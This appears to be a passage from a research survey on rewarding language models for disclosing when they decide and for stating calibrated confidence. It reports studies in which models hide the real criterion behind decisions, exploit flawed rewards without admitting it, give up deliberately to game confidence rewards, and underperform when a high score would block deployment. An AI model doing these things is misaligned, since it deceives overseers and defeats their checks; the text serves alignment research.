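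Reinforcement learning can strengthen timely announcements only if the model sometimes writes them. *Do models say what they learn?* (2025) shows this limit in a different setting. Arditi, Li and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a small chat model, on invented loan applications, rewarding it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. It followed the rule in about 99.5% of 2,000 new cases but never gave nationality as a reason, citing other factors instead. For example, when a 65-year-old's expenses exceeded his income by $1,090, the model called this a minor concern if he was Canadian and a sign of high risk if he was American.

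Arditi and colleagues observe that training can hardly reinforce a statement that never appears. They also tried rules based on age, education and other attributes. Training tended to make statements of the real criterion more common if they had been associated with correct answers beforehand, and rarer if they had not. Rewarding correct answers is unlikely to increase announcements that the model has already decided, so a developer would probably have to teach the model to make these announcements first, then reward them.

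A model could also learn when to announce without learning anything about its own state. Wang and Zhu found that, by their measure, commitment came after 13% of the trace on the easiest competition maths problems and after 63% on the hardest. A model that timed its announcement by the apparent difficulty of the question would close much of the average gap. A tester could detect this by comparing traces on the same question, where difficulty is constant but the commitment point still varies.

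Another problem with combining both aims in one reward is that the model can trade correctness for disclosure. *When to Think, When to Speak* describes a way to avoid this in an experiment that rewarded shorter stretches of private reasoning. The experiment adjusted the rewards within each group so that every correct rollout had a positive advantage and every wrong one had a negative advantage, and it used brevity only to rank the correct rollouts. Applied to announcements, this method would prevent training from reinforcing a wrong guess that was announced promptly. But it discards groups in which all answers are right, which would remove many of the easy questions on which early decisions are most common.

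### Announcements that fulfil themselves

An announcement is a prediction of the model's own answer, and it is in the model's context when the model answers. Writing "I have settled on C" can therefore make C the answer, even if the model had not settled on one when it wrote the sentence.

Economists and statisticians reward forecasters with scoring rules, formulas that turn a stated probability and the outcome into a score. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on these rules assumes the forecast has no effect on the event, an assumption McCarthy made explicit in 1956. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens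 when the forecast can affect the event.

They write $p$ for the published forecast and $f(p)$ for what the forecaster believes will happen once $p$ is public. A forecast is honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that $f(p) = p$. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

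$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

A forecast of 30% would be wrong because announcing it would make the true probability 24.6%. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each make the true probability equal to the forecast, so the AI has three honest forecasts to choose from.

The score affects that choice. Under the quadratic rule, a standard proper scoring rule, a forecast $p$ for an event with true probability $q$ has the expected score

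$$S(p, q) = 2\,[\,pq + (1-p)(1-q)\,] - p^2 - (1-p)^2$$

The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both score 0.82, while 60% scores only 0.52. A forecast of 100% raises the probability of a run to 94.6% and scores 0.892, even though it is inaccurate. The AI therefore gets its best score by exaggerating the danger and helping to cause a run.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where only one forecast is honest and a different forecast scores higher. Among honest forecasts, the rule favours extreme ones over those in between. With two outcomes and a limit on the forecaster's influence, a designer can make the error as small as desired, but only with a rule that rewards accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.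 Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but its model has only two outcomes.

The illustrative reward for announcements is not a proper scoring rule, so these theorems do not apply to it directly, but it has the same weakness. For example, a model at step 1 might go on to answer B in 60% of continuations and C in 40%. If it writes "I have settled on B" or "I have settled on C", it then gives the announced answer nearly every time. Either announcement comes true with a gap of zero, even though the model had not settled on an answer when it wrote it.

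Training favours announcements that the model never takes back, much as it favours extreme forecasts. In the coat example, a model might announce £80 at step 2, notice its mistake and settle on the correct £75 at step 7 of 10. The abandoned announcement sets $a$ to 10, so the penalty is 0.15 and the reward is 0.85. Sticking to £80 would earn 0, so the correctness term still favours the correction. But the car-park recommendation has no answer key, so only the penalty is left, and the model would do best never to change its mind after an announcement.

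In models without this training, naming an answer seldom seems to cause the decision. In the grid task, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* counted 29 explicit mentions of a direction as the answer before the model committed and 1,751 after. Rewarding earlier announcements might change that pattern by encouraging the model to name an answer before it has decided.

Oesterheld and colleagues find that forecasts become honest if training improves the forecast while holding the outcome distribution fixed, so the forecaster can't gain by shifting the outcome. They also mention earlier proposals to have an AI predict what would happen if nobody read its prediction. A tester could do something similar by deleting the announcement and sampling several answers from the text before it. If those answers split between B and C, the announcement was false when the model wrote it. To find when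 the model committed to an answer, the tester would also have to regenerate the later steps without the announcement, which takes much more computation.

The steps must be regenerated with some randomness. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) points out that if a model always picks its most probable next token, restarting it partway through its own trace reproduces the rest. A detector that relied on such restarts would date every decision to step 1, so the reward would favour announcing immediately on every question.

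Deleting the announcement removes its influence within one trace but not over the course of training. If early announcements receive more reward, the model may gradually start to favour one answer as soon as it reads the question. Its announcement at step 1 would then pass even the stricter test. The model would report its decisions honestly but think less before making them, and the developer would have to monitor accuracy on hard questions to notice.

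### Announcing every time

A model can also disclose every early decision by claiming one in every trace. Suppose the stricter test, with announcements removed, finds an early decision in 600 of 1,000 traces. The table compares a model that always announces an early decision with a hypothetical, more selective model.

| | Always announces | Announces selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Early decisions announced (of 600) | 600 | 450 |
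| False announcements (of 400) | 400 | 40 |
| Recall | 100% | 75% |
| Precision | 60% | 92% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 82.5% |

Recall is the share of early decisions that the model announces, and precision is the share of announcements that are true. The model that always announces has perfect recall, but its precision of 60% is just the proportion of early decisions in the sample, so an overseer learns nothing from its announcements. With the selective model, an announcement raises the probability of an early decision from 60% to 92%, and the absence of one lowers it to 29%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of traces without an early decision in which the model makes no announcement. It distinguishes the two models because a policy that ignores the model's state always scores 50%.

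Leaving the announcements in place during testing could hide the problem. If writing "I have settled" made the model stick to its answer in the other 400 traces, those traces would also count as early decisions, and precision would appear to be 100%.

One remedy is to penalise false announcements. Suppose a true announcement earns 1 point and a false one loses $k$ points. If 60% of decisions are early, announcing every time earns $0.6 - 0.4k$ points on average, which is positive unless $k$ is at least 1.5. The penalty has to be larger when early decisions are more common. If 98% were early, as on the tool-choice questions of Datta and colleagues, $k$ would have to be at least 49. A penalty that high would discourage a model from announcing on maths problems unless it was almost certain it had already decided, so a developer would have to set $k$ separately for different kinds of task.

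### Teaching a model to admit what swayed it

No direct test of an announcement reward is available, so the nearest evidence comes from training models to disclose other things. Some such training seems necessary, because reinforcement learning on outcomes doesn't reliably produce these disclosures. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) examined models that had learned to exploit flaws in their reward. Even the models that frequently did so were inconsistent about mentioning it in their traces, and they usually mentioned it only in passing.

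Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to instil the habit before reinforcement learning began. They added cues pointing to wrong answers in multiple-choice questions, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, or a line of metadata that seemed to leak the answer. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small chat model, on each question with and without a cue. When the cue changed the answer and the trace did not mention this, they had a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, edit the reasoning from the run without the cue so that it gave the cued answer and cited the cue as the reason. When the cue made no difference, they used the original reasoning, so that the model would also learn when not to mention a cue.

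They fine-tuned the model on these examples for two of the seven cues. Then they ran reinforcement learning that deliberately rewarded the cued wrong answers, to imitate a reward with a flaw that the developer has missed. Their main measure was the share of responses in which the model exploited a cue without admitting it:

$$\text{undetected} = (1 - \text{verbalisation rate}) \times \text{cue influence rate}$$

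The verbalisation rate is the share of cue-influenced answers whose traces admit the influence. On the five cues left out of the fine-tuning, the undetected share, where the trace did not admit the influence, was 6% for the fine-tuned model, 88% for a model without the fine-tuning and 99% for a model that had first learned to ignore cues. All three models ended up following the cues almost every time, so the improvement came entirely from more frequent admissions.

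Fine-tuning raised the verbalisation rate on those five cues from 8% to 43%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 94% without rewarding admissions directly. A likely reason is that rollouts mentioning a cue were more likely to give the cued answer, which was rewarded. The effect also extended to cues the model had not been trained on. When Turpin and colleagues withheld three cues from both stages, the undetected share on those three was 15%, compared with 63% for the model without fine-tuning.

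The admissions became less discriminating later in training. Balanced accuracy on cues left out of the fine-tuning rose from 68% before reinforcement learning to 77% partway through, then fell to 57% as the model began to admit influence almost every time. This was reasonable in this environment, because 90% of the training questions had a cue and the model had learned to follow it. The wording also became less useful. In early admissions, the model mostly named both the cued answer and the answer that the analysis supported, but in later ones it mostly just noted a hint toward some option. Announcements could degrade in the same way, from reports of when the model decided into a stock phrase near the start of every trace.

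A developer could apply the same method to announcements by finding the commitment point in existing traces and inserting a true announcement there. But the model would then have to recognise the moment of a decision, which nothing in the text marks. This is quite different from recognising a cue, which is text in the prompt that the model can see and quote.

The "post-hoc" cue, one of the seven, comes closer. The experimenters made the model begin with a wrong answer, then asked it to reason without being anchored by that answer. After fine-tuning, the model often wrote that its earlier answer was influencing its analysis. A small model can therefore learn to acknowledge a prior commitment when that commitment appears in the text.

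The training may also have affected the fine-tuned model's answers to ordinary questions without cues, where it sometimes wrote that it was "biased toward one of the first options" it had considered. Turpin and colleagues could not tell whether the model had made this up or was reporting a real effect of the order of the options. Forcing the model to answer before each such statement would help settle this by showing whether it already leaned toward the option it named.

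### Confessing after the answer

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to make its disclosures outside the reasoning trace, in a "confession" written after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it complied with each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it gained by cheating and gets more reward for admitting it. On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases on average.

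One experiment tested what happens when the judge is easy to fool. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and a weak model that was bad at counting judged both the letter and the confession. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became worse at spotting failures. The model's confessions still improved, and by the end it admitted nearly all its failures.

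Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by arguing that honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. If an honest attempt at a coding task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and cheating has a 50% chance, the model will cheat. A lie in the confession might also fool the judge half the time, but an honest admission earns more if the judge accepts it more often than that. The judge can usually confirm the admission, because the model only has to point to the line where it cheated.

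Confessions would avoid two of the problems with announcements in the trace. If the model writes "I had settled on B by step 3" after giving its answer, the statement cannot influence the decision, and a tester can check it by forcing answers from the original trace. Because the confession is rewarded separately, the model also cannot gain by guessing quickly and sacrificing correctness for disclosure. But a monitor watching the trace as the model writes it would get the information too late to intervene at step 3. The school in the car-park example would still have it before signing a contract.

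The argument that honesty is easiest applies less well to timing. A judge can count the words in a sentence once someone points to it, but it cannot determine from the text when a decision happened. It would need forced answers or a probe, and these two methods can place the same decision several steps apart. A denial such as "I had not decided before step 12" is even harder to check, because there is no single step to inspect and the judge would have to test every earlier one.

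The model may also lack information about when it decided. OpenAI reports that almost all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not detected. An early commitment may often go unreported for the same reason, since tracking when it formed doesn't help the model. Existing results on hidden influences are not encouraging either. When Barak and colleagues tested whether a monitor could detect that a hint or bias had affected an answer, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the trace. In another test, the model read that a high score would prevent its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform. It often admitted to submitting wrong answers but left out the reason, and this omission seems to have become more common after training.

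A model could still plausibly tell when it has decided. Barak and colleagues note that a confessing model can draw on the activations from its earlier reasoning, including information it never wrote down, whereas an outside monitor has only the text. They suggest comparing a model's confessions about its own transcripts with its confessions about another model's. This comparison would suit timing well and requires no reinforcement learning. A tester would ask a model to name the commitment step in its own traces and in another model's, then check both sets with forced answers. If the model did equally well on both, it would probably be inferring the timing from the text, as any reader could. If it did clearly better on its own traces, a reward for announcements could build on a real ability.

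### A faithfulness reward with no measurable gain

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, added a faithfulness bonus to reinforcement learning itself, as a reward for announcements would do. They trained Qwen3-8B to follow a group conversation and decide at each point whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Speaking was the right choice in about 13% of cases. Their reward was

$$r = \text{correct} \times (1 + 0.3 \times \text{dep})$$

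where "dep" is 1 if finishing the reasoning leads to a different decision from cutting it off partway, and 0 otherwise. A correct decision therefore earned 1.3 if the later reasoning had changed it and 1 if it had not. The bonus resembles a reward on timing, because it requires that the model had not yet committed at the cut.

The quality of the decisions hardly changed. On a scale that weights speaking and silence equally, the model scored 0.536 before this training and 0.520 after training for correctness alone. With two versions of the faithfulness bonus, it scored 0.549 and 0.500. Mendi and Bent treat these two scores as indistinguishable from the rest.

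They also measured how much the content of the reasoning affected decisions. Cutting off the original model's reasoning halfway through changed 27.7% of its decisions. Replacing all of it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. The difference, 12.6 percentage points, is an estimate of how much the real text in the first half kept the model to its usual decision. They repeated the measurement for three training runs with each reward.

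| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 4.6 | −7.0 | 11.0 | 2.9 |
| Correctness with faithfulness bonus | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.3 | 8.4 |

The average is higher with the bonus, but runs with the same reward differ by as much as 18 points, and none of the six reaches the original 12.6. Comparing only the second runs would have shown a large gain from the bonus, and comparing only the third runs would have shown a loss. An experiment on announcements would therefore need several runs for each reward.

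Mendi and Bent suggest that the bonus measured the wrong thing. Without any reasoning, Qwen3-8B chose to speak in 98.9% of the cases where it should have stayed silent. Cutting a trace short pushes the model toward this behaviour, whatever the missing text contained. The model could therefore earn the bonus if its answer depended on having some reasoning present, even if the content of that reasoning made no difference. A detector based on forced answers could make the same mistake by recording a change of answer caused by the interruption. The filler comparison would have to be part of the reward as well as a test afterwards.

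The stated reasons seemed to improve. The reason given in the trace matched the dataset's label for the situation in 37.8% of cases before training, 42.5% after training for correctness and 47.4% with the bonus. But probes run before the reasoning began found no reliable sign of the reason the model later stated. The labels were also hard to apply, and two human annotators agreed on only 38% of a sample of traces. So although the explanations looked more convincing, this was not good evidence that they were more faithful. Judges could similarly disagree about whether a freely worded announcement such as "B looks right" means that the model has settled on an answer. A fixed phrase would be easier to score, but it could also be easier for the model to learn to produce by rote.

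The experiment provides only weak evidence about models that hide early decisions, because Qwen3-8B seems to have decided late on this task. Through the first three quarters of the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC between 0.64 and 0.68, barely better than the 0.63 of a classifier that saw only the conversation. The probe's AUC rose to 0.98 at the end. A truthful announcement would therefore usually come in the last quarter of the trace, which makes the task a useful control for any model that has learned to announce its decisions on other tasks. If such a model wrote "I have settled" near the start of these traces, it would probably have learned the phrase without learning to report when it decides.

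## Scoring stated confidence against correctness

A model can also state how likely its answer is to be right. This is much easier to check than an announcement that it has decided, because the tester only needs an answer key and doesn't have to find out when the model decided. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Several groups have used reinforcement learning to train models to state calibrated confidence. Their experiments show how models respond when part of the reward depends on what they write about themselves.

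Rewarding correctness alone does not make a model calibrated. A wrong answer earns 0 whatever confidence the model states, so always stating full confidence does not lower the reward.

### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a reward that depends on both the answer and the confidence. They called the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong with its answer, and then states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is

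$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared error is the Brier score, a standard measure in weather forecasting. A right answer given with 70% confidence earns 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, and a wrong one earns −0.7² = −0.49.

Suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The expected penalty is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, which simplifies to $p - 2pq + q^2$. Subtracting this from $p$, the expected reward for correctness, gives

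$$E[R] = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term vanishes only when $q = p$, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right, as with any proper scoring rule. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model still gains from finding better answers. Choosing an answer with an 80% chance of being right over one with a 60% chance raises the expected reward from 0.36 to 0.64.

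The model states its confidence after it has answered, so the number cannot cause the answer in the way a self-fulfilling announcement can. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn tiny differences in reward into large advantages, and Damani and colleagues also dropped this step.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers sorted by stated confidence. They also trained a second model on maths problems.

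| Training and test | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, correctness reward | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Maths, tested on maths | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Maths, tested on five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

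Before any of this training, the model's calibration error on the six other datasets was 0.40. Training for correctness made it worse, while RLCR roughly halved it to 0.21, which is still large. On unfamiliar questions, the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers in different rollouts, so the probabilities added up to more than 1.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its error on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09, while asking the correctness-trained model to write one reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

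The analysis did help smaller classifiers. Damani and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was right from the model's text, with the stated confidence removed. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did better on text from the RLCR model than on ordinary traces. A classifier with 7 billion parameters did about equally well on both, presumably because it could detect the weak points in a solution without the analysis. Small monitors might therefore benefit most when a model writes out an analysis of its uncertainty.

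### Earning reward with a wrong answer

A model can make its stated confidence accurate by deliberately answering wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Under RLCR this earns 0, less than an honest attempt with some chance of success earns on average. Damani and colleagues prove that any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties can give the same protection if correctness carries enough weight, but a rule with unbounded penalties may not.

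The best-known unbounded rule is the logarithmic score, which adds $\ln q$ to the reward if the answer is right and $\ln(1-q)$ if it is wrong. If a model has an even chance of being right, an honest attempt with a stated confidence of 0.5 earns 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 + ln 1 = 0, so the model gets more reward by answering wrong on purpose. Under RLCR, the honest attempt would average 0.25.

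The table gives the average reward for an honest attempt under five reward functions. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 or almost exactly 0 under all of them, so a negative entry means the model earns more by answering wrong on purpose than by making an honest attempt.

| Reward | 20% chance of being right | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
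| Correctness minus twice the squared error | −0.12 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.30 | −0.19 | 0.30 |
| Correctness plus 0.19 × logarithmic score | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Minus squared error, nothing for correctness | −0.16 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Damani and colleagues proved that the logarithmic score has this flaw and demonstrated it on a toy task. The model saw up to five random draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer, which always counted as wrong. With the logarithmic score, it soon gave the invalid answer nearly every time with zero confidence, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy was zero. With RLCR's reward, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly.

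On HotpotQA, the logarithmic score caused no such collapse, and accuracy was 59.5%, slightly below RLCR's 62.1%. Damani and colleagues did see a collapse there when they rewarded calibration alone. The model began to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, even though it had already been trained for accuracy.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, then showed that models can exploit a combined reward on practical datasets too. They call this confidence reward hacking. Their analysis covers any reward that gives $f(c)$ for a right answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the stated confidence. If the reward is proper, an honest model with a chance $p$ of being right expects to earn

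$$E(p) = p\,f(p) + (1-p)\,g(p), \qquad E'(p) = f(p) - g(p)$$

The slope $E'(p)$ is this simple because the scoring rule is proper, which makes the other terms cancel. A model therefore gains from improving its chances only if a right answer earns more than a wrong one at the same stated confidence. For RLCR the difference is $2p$, which is never negative. With twice the squared error it is $4p - 1$, so a model with less than a 25% chance of being right earns more by lowering that chance. With the logarithmic score, the same happens below about 27%. Giving up completely beats an honest attempt over a much wider range, up to a 50% chance of being right for twice the squared error and 65% for the logarithmic score.

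Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on Qwen 2.5 3B, a small chat model. One dataset was HotpotQA with two source passages removed at random from each question, which made some questions much harder than others.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
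| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness plus 0.19 × logarithmic score | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

Doubling the squared-error penalty reduced the model's correct answers by 16% on easy questions and 53% on hard ones. The model gave up on questions by answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. In theory, the drop should be larger on hard questions, since giving up is more advantageous when the chance of success is low. Answering "Unknown" is reasonable when the necessary passage is missing, but the model also did so on many easy questions it could have answered.

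A developer who compared only calibration errors would have chosen the model that had stopped attempting to answer correctly. That model, trained with the full logarithmic score, had a calibration error of 0.02 and an overall accuracy of 9.5%. The model trained with RLCR's reward had a calibration error of 0.06 and an accuracy of 41.7%.

The hacking also varied widely between datasets. On one set of difficult maths problems, both exploitable rewards reduced the 3B model's accuracy to almost zero. On an easier maths set and on the ordinary HotpotQA, doubling the squared error had hardly any effect. A somewhat larger model, Qwen 3 4B, did best on the difficult maths set with the full logarithmic score, although many badly formatted answers complicate that comparison. A developer therefore can't conclude from one successful run that a reward is safe.

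One of two ways Tan and colleagues suggest to build a safe reward is to shrink the logarithmic score until correctness outweighs it. Multiplying the score by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, removes the incentive to give up for any confidence above 1/203, and limiting the stated confidence to that range removes the remaining incentive.

The other starts from an exam with negative marking. A right answer earns 1, a blank earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, so a student should answer only if the chance of being right is above $t$. Across many such exams with different thresholds, a model that states 70% confidence in effect answers every exam with a threshold below 70% and leaves the others blank. Tan and colleagues prove that a weighted average over these exams always gives a reward that is safe from this kind of hacking. With the weight $2(1-t)$, the average equals RLCR's reward.

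### Asking about the reasoning as well

RLCR scores one number, the model's confidence in its answer. A model may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and RLCR then rewards it for being confident. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, added a second number, the model's confidence that its reasoning is sound. The model states both after it has answered. If $c_a$ is its confidence in the answer and $c_r$ its confidence in the reasoning, the reward is RLCR's minus an extra penalty:

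$$\Omega = \begin{cases} 0.4\,(c_a - c_r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0.15\,c_r^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a model is 90% confident in its answer but only 50% confident in its reasoning. If the answer is right, the model loses 0.4 × 0.4² = 0.064 for the mismatch. If the answer is wrong, the model loses 0.15 × 0.5² = 0.0375 on top of RLCR's penalty of 0.81.

Lee and Lee trained several models on maths problems and tested them on six maths benchmarks and six others. For Qwen2.5-7B, calibration error on maths was 0.22 with RLCR and 0.18 with RL-ARC. On the other benchmarks, it was 0.20 with RLCR and 0.16 with RL-ARC. RLCR also lowered accuracy in their tests, an effect Damani and colleagues had barely seen on maths. Accuracy on the maths benchmarks was 56.9% with training for correctness alone, 54.8% with RLCR and 56.5% with RL-ARC. The drop was larger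 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, from 59.5% with training for correctness alone to 52.1% with RLCR. The proof that RLCR encourages accuracy applies to the best possible policy, which a limited training run may not reach.

A control experiment shows that part of the improvement in calibration came from a better overall spread of confidence scores, regardless of which answers received them. Lee and Lee shuffled RL-ARC's confidence scores at random among its answers. The shuffled scores had a calibration error of 0.19 on both sets of benchmarks, slightly better than RLCR's real scores. The better spread therefore accounts for most of the gain over RLCR on maths, but on the other benchmarks most of the gain depended on giving each answer the right score. Even there, the model's confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a random right answer got a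 higher confidence than a random wrong one (the AUC) was 0.54 with both methods.

The extra penalty also makes the reward slightly improper. For a model with a 50% chance of being right, the reward is highest at an answer confidence of 47% and a reasoning confidence of 34%. This mild bias toward underconfidence may help, because these models usually start out overconfident.

The reward doesn't check the reasoning itself, since both parts of the penalty depend on whether the answer is right. The model's stated confidence in its reasoning could therefore become a second estimate of whether its answer is right. Lee and Lee report that this confidence became more accurate, and that right answers with wrong reasoning became rarer. But they used a language model to judge the reasoning, and they warn that it makes mistakes.

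### Why the stated numbers cluster

Models tend to use only a few high numbers when they state their confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three open models before any calibration training (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026). Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and wrong answers had nearly the same high numbers as right ones. Wang and colleagues call this starting distribution the confidence prior.

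The prior matters because, as with announcements, reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model already writes. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model writes the number $c_i$, $u_i$ the expected score for that number, and $J$ the average score over all the numbers it might write. The strength of the push toward $c_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

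where $\eta_i$ is the model's internal score for that number. The push is proportional to $\pi_i$, so it nearly vanishes for a number that the model hardly ever writes. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right but writes "0.95" in 999 cases out of 1,000 and "0.3" in the other one. The push toward "0.3" is then about 250 times weaker than it would be if the model wrote the two numbers equally often. With eight rollouts per question, "0.3" would appear for fewer than one question in a hundred.

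Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and found that its calibration error fell but its AUC did not rise. The model had shifted between a few confidence scores it used often to match its average accuracy, without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

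Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the success rate is 40%, so the right responses get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%. The average target is still 40%. They then select equal numbers of examples for each target, because 61% of the raw targets were 0% or 100%. The model learns confidence from all the examples but reasoning only from the right ones, so that it doesn't imitate mistakes.

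Starting RLCR from this model reduced calibration error from 0.14 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.31 to 0.18 on general reasoning. The AUC on maths rose from 0.82 to 0.86, and accuracy improved slightly. Starting from this model also improved four other methods for training confidence. Fine-tuning alone lowered the AUC on general reasoning from 0.66 to 0.61.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, also found that stated confidence collapses to a few values, but they attribute this to writing confidence as text. They calculated the effective number of values a model uses as $1/\sum_v p_v^2$, where $p_v$ is the share of answers with confidence $v$. A model that gives 90% confidence for six out of ten answers, 95% for three and 80% for one uses about 2.2 effective values. Every trained model they examined that wrote out its confidence, including RLCR, had fewer than ten.

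Writing confidence as a number also adds noise, because the model samples the number like any other word. If the model should write 70% but writes 60% half the time and 80% the other half, its average is right but its expected squared error is 0.01 higher. The model can avoid this extra error by always writing the same number at a given point, but it still has to learn to write different numbers for different answers.

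Their alternative, CREDO, does not use a written number. The developer reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. After the model has answered and written an analysis of its confidence, the system reads the probabilities of these two tokens and computes

$$c = \frac{P(\text{high})}{P(\text{high}) + P(\text{low})}$$

If the probabilities are 6% and 2%, the confidence is 75%. Because this value varies continuously and involves no sampling, training can adjust it directly through its gradient, whereas RLCR can reinforce a better number only after a rollout contains one. CREDO also uses the confidence to improve accuracy by giving more weight to rollouts whose results were surprising.

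Fan and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3-8B by asking how well a user could filter answers by confidence.

| | CREDO, maths | RLCR, maths | CREDO, code | RLCR, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the most confident half of answers | 98.6% | 95.2% | 88.5% | 80.9% |
| Number of usable confidence thresholds | 372 | 15 | 932 | 12 |

CREDO also solved more problems overall, which explains some of its lead in the first row. The second row matters to anyone who wants to send, say, the least certain 5% of answers to a human reviewer, because with only a dozen thresholds there may be no cut-off close to 5%.

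A finer scale is not enough to calibrate a model. For models that wrote out their confidence, Fan and colleagues replaced each written number with an average over all the numbers the model might have written. This raised the RLCR model's AUC on maths from 0.83 to 0.85 but left its calibration error at about 0.16, which only training could correct.

CREDO's confidence score never appears in the trace, so a monitor that reads only text would not see it unless the developer printed it there. The written analysis seems to have little effect on the score. In a single run without the analysis, accuracy on maths fell from 75.3% to 70.9%, but calibration error hardly changed, from 0.094 to 0.096. A reader who took the analysis as an explanation of the score could therefore be misled. Other methods try to match stated confidence to signals inside the model, which raises the question of what the score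 should measure.

### Calibrated answers with undisclosed decisions

The chance that an answer is right is different from the chance that the model will give it. Damani and colleagues tested the probability a model assigned to its answer while writing it as a measure of confidence. This probability was close to 1 because the model had usually committed to an answer in its reasoning by then, but only 63% of its answers were right.

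RLCR's reward depends on the answer, the stated confidence and the answer key, not on when the model decided or whether its later steps were performative. In the coat example, a model that answers £75 with 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 whether it settled on that price at step 1 or step 7.

Calibrated confidence also need not vary with the question. Wang and colleagues note that a model which is right 70% of the time can state 70% for every answer and have a calibration error of zero. The squared-error reward does favor distinguishing between questions. If half the questions have a 90% chance of success and the other half 50%, stating 70% every time earns 0.49 on average, while stating the true chances earns 0.53. But the extra reward is for knowing which questions are hard, which a model can do without disclosing anything about how it reached its answer.

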